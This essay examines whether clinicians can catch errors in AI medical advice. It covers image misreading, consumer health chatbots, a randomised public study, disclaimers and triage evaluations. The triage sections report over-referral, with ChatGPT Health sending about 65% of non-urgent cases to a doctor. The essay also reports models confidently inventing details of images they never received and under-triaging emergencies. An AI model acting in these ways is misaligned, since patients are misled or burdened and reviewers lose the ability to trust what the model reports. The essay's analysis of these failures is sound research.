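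A doctor may have full authority to reject an AI tool's advice and still have good reasons to accept it anyway. In one example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The specialist can overrule the tool, but she would then have to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool turned out to be right, she could also face a claim for a delayed diagnosis. Accepting the alert is easier for her, though it could put the patient through an unnecessary procedure.

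The claim about regulators is too strong, because the EU's AI Act and the American exemption require only that a professional be able to override or review the output. The claim about detection is well supported by the trials with planted errors, in which trained doctors with time to think failed to catch many mistakes.

An unreliable check can still be worth having. If reviewers stopped six in ten of the potentially severe errors in NOHARM, the rate would fall from 2.9% to about 1.2% of cases for the best system, and from 24.6% to about 10% for the worst. This rough calculation favours the reviewers, because it applies a figure drawn mostly from wrong diagnoses to omissions, which are harder to see, and ignores any mistakes that reviewers add. On these numbers, a hospital would protect patients better by replacing the worst system with the best than by having a doctor review the worst one.

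Other writers draw different conclusions from the same weakness. The Medical Protection Society (2025), which provides doctors with legal protection, calls the case for human sign-off straightforward because people bring professional judgement and understand context. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a related argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but hold that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances and accept the risk. This is a reason to keep doctors involved even if they are poor at catching errors, but it doesn't rebut the argument in *The BMJ*, because it doesn't make them any better at catching those errors.

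Some people would remove doctors from more decisions. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article by the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others, who argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse. The NOHARM trial partly supports this, because many AI systems outscored the doctors who had AI help. But the doctors also contributed useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed, which would be lost if the system worked alone. Hardian Health wants manufacturers to prove that clinicians can rely on some tools without checking each output, while people audit a sample. This change would benefit the firm's clients, though it accepts that manufacturers would need stronger evidence.

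The law professor Nicholson Price takes a position between these. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he observes that much of the work of governing medical AI falls to individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants hospitals and regulators to give these clinicians a clear and limited role, with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants hospitals and regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision, because the places that most need these systems may have few clinicians to supervise them.

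A limited role could build on what reviewers already do well, such as correcting facts, which the doctors in the g-AMIE study did consistently. For the 68-year-old, the reviewing doctor might have to confirm the eGFR and its date, compare the medication list with what the patient wrote, and check that the reply addresses everything she sent, including the photograph of her foot.

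## Checking advice based on images, records and sensor data

When advice is based on typed text, the model and the reviewer start from the same words. With a photograph, scan or heart tracing, the model must first turn the data into words or numbers, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that step. If it misreads the image, a fluent summary can hide the mistake completely. A reviewing doctor can therefore confirm a 68-year-old patient's eGFR only with the printout in view.

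### A kidney result of 28 read as 58

Suppose the printout shows an eGFR of 28 this time. The patient's blood sugar has been high, and she asks whether to take more metformin. The model misreads the first digit and writes in its note to the doctor that her eGFR is 58 and her kidney function is mildly reduced. It recommends raising her dose from 2,000 to 2,500 mg a day. The American label rules out metformin at an eGFR of 28, so she should stop taking it.

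Suppose the doctor sees only the note. She looks up the metformin label and finds no kidney-related limit at an eGFR of 58. She also confirms that the recommendation follows from the result. If she asks the model to justify the dose, it will probably give a sound explanation of why someone with that eGFR and high blood sugar can take more metformin. These checks all succeed because they start from the wrong number. A diabetes specialist with an hour to spare would do no better, since the note would look the same if the result really were 58.

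A second doctor gets the same note, but her screen shows the photograph beside the extracted value. She sees 28 in the photograph and 58 as the extracted value. She can find the error in a few seconds without knowing anything about kidneys, though automation bias may lead her to skip the comparison. The software could ask her to type the number from the photograph before it shows the model's reading, and flag any difference.

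A note that included the patient's creatinine level might have helped the first doctor catch the error. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and they often print both results. By the equation now standard in the US, a 68-year-old woman with an eGFR of 28 has a creatinine of about 1.9 mg/dL, while an eGFR of 58 corresponds to about 1.05. If the model had copied the creatinine correctly, a simple program could have detected the mismatch. This check isn't possible if the photograph doesn't show the creatinine, and most other tests have no equivalent check.

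### How models misread results

*MedRepBench* (2025), a test of how well models read medical reports, found that on laboratory-style pages they repeatedly misread characters in small-print numbers and units, lost their place in complicated tables, and missed marks that flag an abnormal result. The table errors are especially hard to notice because the wrong value may be a real number from another line of the same page.

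In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini to read scanned forms from clinics in Texas. The model read about 88% of the scores correctly on tests of memory and thinking, and 97.5% on questionnaires about attention disorders. On the memory tests, about a third of the errors were misread numbers, and another 14% were numbers that did not appear on the page. In one example, the model filled in scores of 1, 2 and 0 for three unanswered questions, so a reviewer who saw only those scores would not know that anything was missing.

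People make copying errors too. *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026) compared a model with manual transcription on 20 eye-test reports. Depending on the type of report, people copied 95% to 100% of the values correctly, and the model copied 97% to 100% correctly when it had to fill in a fixed template. But some of the model's errors swapped the left and right eyes' values, which could lead clinicians to treat the wrong eye.

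Average accuracy also doesn't show how much harm each error could do. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on handwritten Indian prescriptions. Because inventing a drug and misreading a legible dose carry very different risks, it scored the models on four separate measures, and no model came first on all of them.

Models are much more reliable when the numbers are in text. Sohn Lab's *Demonstrating the Reliability of Reasoning-Capable Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* reports that GPT-5-mini reached at least 99% accuracy on six tasks that involved finding and judging numbers in written radiology reports. The photograph is therefore probably the weak point in the metformin case, and receiving the result as data directly from the laboratory would avoid that problem.

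Asking the model to read the photograph again may not help. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested chatbots on the eye chart with letter Es pointing in different directions. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%, yet the models repeated their earlier answers 96% to 100% of the time. So a model that misreads 28 as 58 could well do so on every attempt.

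A second model is a better check. Hsu and colleagues had two models read each page and sent it to a person only if the models disagreed. The models agreed on 64% of the pages, and 97.5% of the values on those pages were correct. This saves a lot of work, but nobody would look at the remaining errors. Both models came from OpenAI, so they may also share some weaknesses.

### Easy questions that the newest models still get wrong

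Most of these studies used small or older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects.

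The test questions involve things like coffee mugs and neon signs, not medicine, and the researchers deliberately chose ones that some model had already failed. More than half the questions include a picture, which also raises the share of visual errors. A hospital therefore can't use the 73% figure to estimate how often a model will misread a kidney result.

Two of the findings still matter for reviewers. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such small errors can be hard to notice in medical data. A doctor would question an eGFR of 580, but 58 is only mildly reduced and plausible for a woman of 68. The researchers also found that extra reasoning did little for vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its score for consistently correct answers from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic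 questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Longer reasoning may therefore improve a model's advice about metformin without helping it read the printout more accurately.

### Tests that remove or change the image

A model can also give the right answer without using the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66% to 38%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that models had learned which answers are common, or had seen some of the questions in training. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3%, because it usually declined to answer, which was the safest behaviour for a patient.

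The researchers then replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A large part of the drop probably came from answers that did not follow the image, though some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about images that nobody had supplied. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, with heart attack and melanoma among the most common. If the 68-year-old's upload failed, a model might describe a kidney result it had never received. A reviewer would need the source files to see that the photograph was missing, because the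 note would look like an ordinary summary.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released new models, so these rates may be out of date. A hospital can still use the method by removing or swapping images in a sample of its own cases and checking whether the advice changes.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) systematically tested eight systems on chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. A system that uses the image should change its answer. The four that did use the image changed only about half of their correct answers. One medical model answered yes to every question. A language model that received no images scored 55%, ahead of two systems that did.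 All eight systems had freely available weights, and several were small, so the leading commercial models may do better.

A patient's text can also override what the image shows. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, put false clinical claims into questions about scans, X-rays, heart tracings and tissue slides. The best of the ten models tested, most of which were small or old, answered only 38% of these questions correctly. The models' average scores across the whole benchmark were lowest for tissue slides and heart tracings. A patient who writes "my kidneys are fine" may make the model more likely to misread an image.

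### Explanations and evidence

A model can misread a result and still explain its advice well. Gu and colleagues reviewed models' reasoning by hand and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. They also found that when a model misread the image at the start, its later reasoning often amplified the mistake. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the reasoning that models wrote with an image and without one. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a detailed description whether the model used an image.

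The model's confidence is not a much better guide. In the chest X-ray study, the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image than when it did not. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The models could answer "I don't know", but many gave wrong findings with full confidence.

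A reviewer can test a model's claim against the evidence behind it, because the evidence would look different if the claim were wrong. For example, a model might read an eGFR of 58 from a photograph of a lab printout and say that this allows a higher dose. Its explanation of why 58 allows that dose would be the same whatever the printout showed, but the reviewer can check the number against the photograph.

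The evidence a model shows for its answer also needs checking. A model may draw a box around the part of an image that supports its answer, but such markers can be in the wrong place even when the answer is correct, as in one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception outside medicine. For the kidney result, an enlarged picture of two digits would not be enough, because the digits might come from the wrong line. The reviewer needs to see the test name, units and date on the same strip of paper, and be able to open the whole page.

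### What the reviewer should see

Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI*, compare one common way of building multimodal models to a clinical team that has to summarise a patient's blood tests, scans and tissue slides before hearing the question. The team then loses access to the originals and must answer from its summary. The researchers say that extracting information without the wider context would be poor practice for a clinician. A doctor who approves advice after reading only a model's note is in much the same position as that team, except that she didn't write the summary.

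For the metformin question, her screen should show at least the following:

| What the screen shows | In this case | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | The whole printout, with the eGFR line enlarged, and the photograph of the foot | A misread number or an overlooked wound |
| Extracted values | eGFR 58, with its unit, beside that line | A difference between the paper and the note |
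| Missing data | No earlier eGFR, and creatinine outside the picture | A guess in place of a result, or a trend drawn from one reading |
| Origin and date | Photograph from the patient, with the laboratory, the name on the sheet and the day of the blood sample | An old result, or another person's |

The date shown with a blood test result should be the date the sample was taken, since a patient can upload a two-year-old printout. The source of a record also matters, because a hospital's medication list records what doctors prescribed, while the patient's own list may be closer to what she takes. If the two disagree, the reviewer should see both, because leaving one out of the summary is a clinical decision.

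Missing data are the hardest item to display, because the software needs a way to determine which data should be there. Banerji and colleagues point out that clinicians order tests in sequence and for particular reasons, so a missing test may mean, for example, that no doctor thought the patient needed it, that the patient declined it, or that the result is at another hospital. A screen can't always show which reason applies, but it can at least show "not found" instead of leaving the item out. Sample quality matters too. Red blood cells sometimes burst while a nurse is drawing blood, which can make potassium look dangerously high, and laboratories usually add a comment when they notice it. A model that copies the number correctly but omits the comment misleads the doctor.

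Reviewers also need to see the sensor data behind the advice. If a watch shows an average resting heart rate of 62 for the week, the reviewer should be able to see that the patient took it off for three nights. To check for an irregular heartbeat, she would need the tracing, since an average can look normal when the rhythm is not. Nobody can read a month of second-by-second data, so the software has to select which parts to show, and it should let the reviewer open the stretch of recording behind each claim.

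All this adds to the reviewer's work, and a screen full of documents could hide the one that matters. A sensible compromise is to show the source beside only those values that would change the advice if they were wrong. For metformin, those are the eGFR, the current dose and little else. The wound needs its own place on the screen, whether or not the model mentioned it.

### When the reviewer needs specialist skill

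Any clinician can compare two printed numbers, but showing a family doctor a CT scan beside the model's reading of it is much less useful, because she may be unable to tell whether the reading is right. The FDA treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device even if it reports only to a doctor, but FDA clearance doesn't give that doctor the skill to check the software's reading of a particular scan.

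Often, only a specialist would notice the errors models make on scans. *RadMatch* (2026) audited 13 models that write CT reports and found that most added, per report, between 0.4 and 3.2 significant claims that the reference report did not support. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases chosen to be difficult, and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. A reviewer therefore has to read the entire image herself to discover a missed second finding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CaseScope*, found that wrong answers on tissue slides tended to be a disease well known for looking like the true one, which is the mistake a non-specialist would be most likely to accept.

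Some radiology training may not be enough to check a model's reading of a scan. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, introduced a set of hard radiology cases on which every leading model at first did worse than trainee radiologists. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* then reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for the trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Because the model is more accurate than trainees on such cases, a trainee reviewing it might catch some of its errors but could easily overrule correct readings as well. Models trained on clinical images may widen the gap. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes one trained on nearly a million brain imaging studies, which outperformed general models and more reliably resisted misleading clinical assumptions.

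However, Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, review studies in which non-expert doctors with AI help read chest X-rays about as well as expert radiologists. They caution that such results generally come from retrospective and often small studies. In *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), three doctors who were not radiologists took 16% less time to read X-rays of bones and joints with a model's help. These studies show that AI can help non-specialists on average, but not that they would notice its mistakes.

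Whether the reviewer needs a specialist's skill also depends on what the advice tells the patient to do. Suppose the 68-year-old uploads a photograph of a mole. A family doctor can safely approve "have a dermatologist look at this", because if the model is wrong the patient loses only some time and money. Approving "this is harmless, and you don't need to see anyone" requires someone who can recognise an early melanoma and who knows when a phone photograph is too poor to judge. Similarly, a family doctor can see that the patient's foot ulcer needs attention today, but neither the doctor nor the model can tell from a photograph whether the infection has reached the bone.

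If a radiologist has written a report, a non-specialist reviewer can check the model's advice against that report instead of the scan. Without a report, she can approve a referral or an urgent appointment, but should leave reading the scan to someone qualified.

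## Advice given to patients with no clinician involved

When the 68-year-old asks a chatbot about her metformin at home, no clinician compares its answer with her printout. The developer can still oversee the system by having doctors test it before launch and staff study complaints afterwards, but nobody with medical training looks at her case unless she or the model brings someone in. Until then, her only protections are any warning attached to the answer, the model's tendency to refer users to a doctor, and her own judgement.

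### The main consumer products of 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic all let people connect medical records to a chatbot. Microsoft's service is in preview for American subscribers to Microsoft 365 (*About Copilot Health*). Amazon offers Health AI through its shopping site, and the assistant can draw on customers' health purchases as well as their records. Google sells its Health Coach for $9.99 a month (Google, 2026). The companies state very similar limits in their announcements, including Google's *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*. Most of the companies also report some work by clinicians. For example, Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* mentions a panel of over 230 physicians.

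| Product | What it accepts | What the maker says it is not for | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Medical records, Apple Health data, photos and files | Diagnosis or treatment | Over 260 physicians gave feedback on replies, and physicians tested the feature before release |
| Copilot Health | Medical records, data from wearables, details the user types | Diagnosing or treating medical conditions | An in-house clinical team helped develop it, with advice from the outside panel |
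| Amazon Health AI | Medical records, lab results, medications, health purchases | Diagnosis or treatment without a care provider's support | A clinical team judged its performance in artificial conversations |
| Google Health Coach | Data from wearables, medical records, PDFs, photos of meals | Using records to diagnose, treat or monitor disease | An advisory panel and Google's own clinical staff helped shape the guidance |

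The products do more than these limits suggest. Microsoft invites people to ask what their symptoms might mean. One of Amazon's sample questions is which allergy drugs are safe with the customer's current prescriptions, and any useful reply would be individual medical advice under the definition Vedadi and colleagues used. Saying that a product doesn't diagnose matters to the companies because device law depends on a product's intended purpose, but it doesn't help a patient decide what to do with an answer that reads like a diagnosis. The marketing can also undercut the warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* reports that OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "better than clinician level", a claim its health lead immediately softened.

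Anthropic's written rules are stricter. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company's use policy requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output in high-risk uses, such as diagnosis and patient care, before anyone finalises it or passes it on. Yet Anthropic also lets people connect their own records so that Claude can explain their test results. The review rule makes sense for a clinic that builds a service on Claude, but a person asking about her own blood test usually has no professional to review the answer.

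Amazon's assistant comes closest to giving patients access to a clinician, since it can connect them to one at One Medical, Amazon's primary care company, by message, by video or in person. Other AI agents review conversations live and can pass a case to a human. Amazon says the assistant directs customers to a human provider when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. That protects patients only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and models often give wrong answers with full confidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Verily rolls out consumer app for free health guidance, AI agent* describes a different approach, in which the app can connect people to licensed clinicians who review their records.

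After launch, developers depend partly on users to report mistakes. Microsoft asks users to press a thumbs-down button if a response seems inaccurate or unsafe, but this can only catch errors that users notice. Choosing which conversations to sample for review is also hard. OpenAI found that people with early access to ChatGPT's separate health section had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, so reviewers who looked only at that section would have missed most of the advice.

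### A randomised study with the public

Testing a model with doctors or artificial patients leaves out the person who will use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues instead recruited 1,298 ordinary adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

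The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
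|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the people who used models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when given the whole scenario, because people often left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

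Many participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when it had come up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a small change in wording could reverse the advice.

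Poor communication explains less of the result for choosing a course of action. The models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time when given all the facts, so even a participant who described everything and followed the advice exactly would have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of cases, more often than the real ones, and their scores poorly predicted how people would do in the same scenario. This is a problem for Amazon's tests, because its clinical team also used artificial conversations. Such tests can reveal dangerous advice given to someone who describes chest pain clearly, but may not show what happens when a real person mentions the pain last or not at all.

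The study has two important limits. Participants received £2.25 to act out someone else's illness, so they lacked a real patient's fear and bodily sensations. The data date from August to October 2024, and the models are now old. OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing context and recognising when someone needs urgent care, which are two of the weaknesses in the transcripts. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between the medical knowledge in a model and what people get from it. Repeating the study with current models would help settle this.

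Later research with real patients doesn't fill the gap. In the Boston study of AMIE, a doctor watched every chat, and Live Well News points out that there was no comparison group. Google's randomised trial with Included Health takes place within a virtual care service, so its results may not apply to someone using a chatbot at home without such a service.

### Disclaimers

The simplest substitute for a clinician is a disclaimer telling the user that the model is not a clinician. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often models include this disclaimer. They used 500 commonly searched medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. In early 2025, they submitted each item three times to every model in the study, including versions released since 2022.

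The share of answers to medical questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave no disclaimers.

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a disclaimer with about 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average of the four image-reading models from 2025 would be about 10%. Disclaimers did become rare in the other companies' models, but the overall decline for images seems smaller than reported.

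The rate of disclaimers also varied with the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. Across all models, the rates were 5.2% for test results and 2.5% for medication. The 68-year-old's question about a kidney test and a diabetes drug falls into both categories.

Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. This excluded "I suggest you consult your physician", which is arguably more useful because it tells the patient to do something. They also tested the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a consumer app's screen. Anthropic now says it designs Claude to include disclaimers that suit the context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet,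 which it had on the market in early 2025, included a disclaimer in 1.8% of its answers to medical questions.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The adaptation matters most, because a warning that is the same in every reply can't help a reader tell a good answer from a bad one, and people may soon stop reading it. The 68-year-old would learn what is missing and what to ask her doctor for from a sentence such as "I have seen only one kidney result, so I can't tell whether this is new."

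### Sending people to the right level of care

A model could make up for many of its limits by reliably recognising when someone needs a clinician. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health can do this. They wrote 60 scenarios and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether they had insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

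ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of the cases that the physicians classed as clear emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised the patient to wait. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that it also unnecessarily sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

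When someone in the scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The 68-year-old might therefore get a less urgent answer about her foot if she added that her daughter thought it was only a blister.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the well-known figure of 52% comes from only four scenarios, two about severe asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each scenario, and 33 of its 64 answers were not urgent enough. The test also made it choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

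Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They instead gave the basic version of all 60 scenarios to six other recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency scenarios, the rate of insufficiently urgent advice depended heavily on the format:

| How the researchers asked | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|
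| Original wording, with a forced choice of letter | 17% |
| A patient's wording, with a forced choice of letter | 21% |
| A patient's wording, with a free written answer | 50% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because in all of those answers the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no category between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", so these answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Also, 60% of the free answers depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report. A conversation could continue from there, but the test ended after one message.

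This reply is a good reason not to say that chatbots miss half of all emergencies, but it is less reassuring about what a patient would do. Someone whose breathing is failing may need treatment before the evening, and advice such as "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" leaves the final decision to the patient. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people tended to underestimate urgency even with a model's help.

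ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that its alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. A supervisor who relied on those alerts to choose conversations for review would have been more likely to see the lower-risk ones. OpenAI has since updated its models, so the fault may no longer exist, but outsiders can find out only by testing again.

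### What a patient can check

Companies leave some of the checking to the patient. OpenAI asks people to compare important details with the original source, and Microsoft tells them to consult a qualified professional if an answer differs from what a health care provider said.

A patient can do some checks better than a distant doctor. If the model misreads the 68-year-old's eGFR of 38 as 58, she can spot the mistake by looking at her printout, provided the reply states the number. If the reply only describes her kidney function as mildly reduced, she has no number to compare. She also knows which tablets she actually takes, whether she has been vomiting, and whether the reply mentioned the photograph of her foot.

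The patient is much less able to judge whether the advice is right for her. Although she can notice that the model ignored a question she asked, she can't tell that it failed to ask one it should have. She could confirm from the drug label that doctors need to weigh benefits and risks at an eGFR of 38, but not whether the benefits outweigh the risks in her case. Participants in the randomised study had the same difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. Two seem to have trusted the model because they thought of it as human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

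Bean and colleagues saw some users steer a conversation away from a model's mistake, and one apparently held back a symptom to test whether the suggested conditions fitted it. These tactics are sensible, but a sick and frightened person may not think of them, and holding back a symptom could be dangerous in an emergency.

Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. Despite having studied nutrition at college, he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months after reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. Illingworth put the same question to four current chatbots. None repeated the error, but he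 found that the problem now is omissions, which users can't see.

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) argues for teaching the public how to use these tools. Lessons based on the transcripts might include giving all the symptoms at the start and asking open questions. But patients don't need lessons before they see a doctor, because the doctor knows what to ask. A model that interviews the user before answering, as g-AMIE does, would put less of this burden on the patient.

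### The case for access

Some patients have no doctor. People's growing reliance on chatbots reflects failures in access to health care more than a liking for the technology, according to a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* described in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026). Amazon makes a similar case for its own product, citing high costs and waits of several weeks for an appointment. If all individual advice required a clinician's approval, people without a clinician could not legally get any, and the shortage of clinicians would remain.

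Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) that a ban would probably fail and might drive people to tools with no safeguards. They propose making the use of these models safer instead of trying to stop it, borrowing from harm reduction, the approach behind needle exchanges. A company can remove a health feature from its app fairly easily, but stopping people from asking a general chatbot about a rash would be much harder.

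The strength of the access argument depends on what a person would do without the chatbot. In the randomised study, people who would otherwise have searched the web gained nothing from the 2024 models and were somewhat worse at identifying the condition. A person who uses a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor may lose a great deal. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a West Health-Gallup survey in which 14% said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a health care provider in the previous 30 days. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, but the figure doesn't show how many.

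The usual safeguard, telling users to discuss the answer with their doctor, works worst for people who don't have one, who are the people the access argument is about. The reply needs to give them a place that will see them, such as a walk-in clinic or an emergency department. The better services are also not equally available, since Google and Microsoft require a subscription and OpenAI keeps what it calls its strongest health model for paying users.

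Klaus and MacCarthy note that only clinicians can use the clinical tools with the lowest rates of severe error in the NOHARM test, and regard these tools as proof that safer advice is possible. Opening them to the public might help, but they answer questions that doctors have written, and the randomised study gives little reason to expect that better answers to doctors' questions will lead to better decisions by patients.

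### The case for restriction

Healthcare Dive reports that ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI noted that chatbots had suggested incorrect diagnoses and recommended unnecessary tests.

The American Medical Association's letters to Congress in April focused on mental health. The AMA asked for disclosure, FDA review and a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* gives the examples of telling someone they have anxiety or depression and recommending medication. The AMA also wants the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to be able to penalise developers that are not open enough about their products. HLTH (2026) lists further requests for continuous safety monitoring, reports of harmful outcomes, limits on the use of personal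 data and stronger protection for children.

AMA leaders say that any chatbot offering mental health support must recognise signs of a crisis and respond properly. The crisis alerts that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested would have failed this requirement. The requirement is one of the AMA leaders' easier requests to enforce, because a regulator can test a chatbot with scripted conversations. A ban on "diagnosis" is harder to enforce because someone has to decide whether "this sounds like depression" counts as one.

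The AMA does not want to remove AI mental health tools altogether. It accepts in its letters that well-designed, purpose-built tools could help people who struggle to get mental health care, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026). But its delegates took a stricter position in June on autonomous AI in general. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that they want laws that let autonomous and semi-autonomous tools diagnose, prescribe and perform similar functions only at the direction of the treating physician. If such a law covered consumer chatbots, a chatbot could not lawfully diagnose a person who has no treating physician. The AMA represents doctors, who have a professional interest in that outcome as well as a concern for safety.

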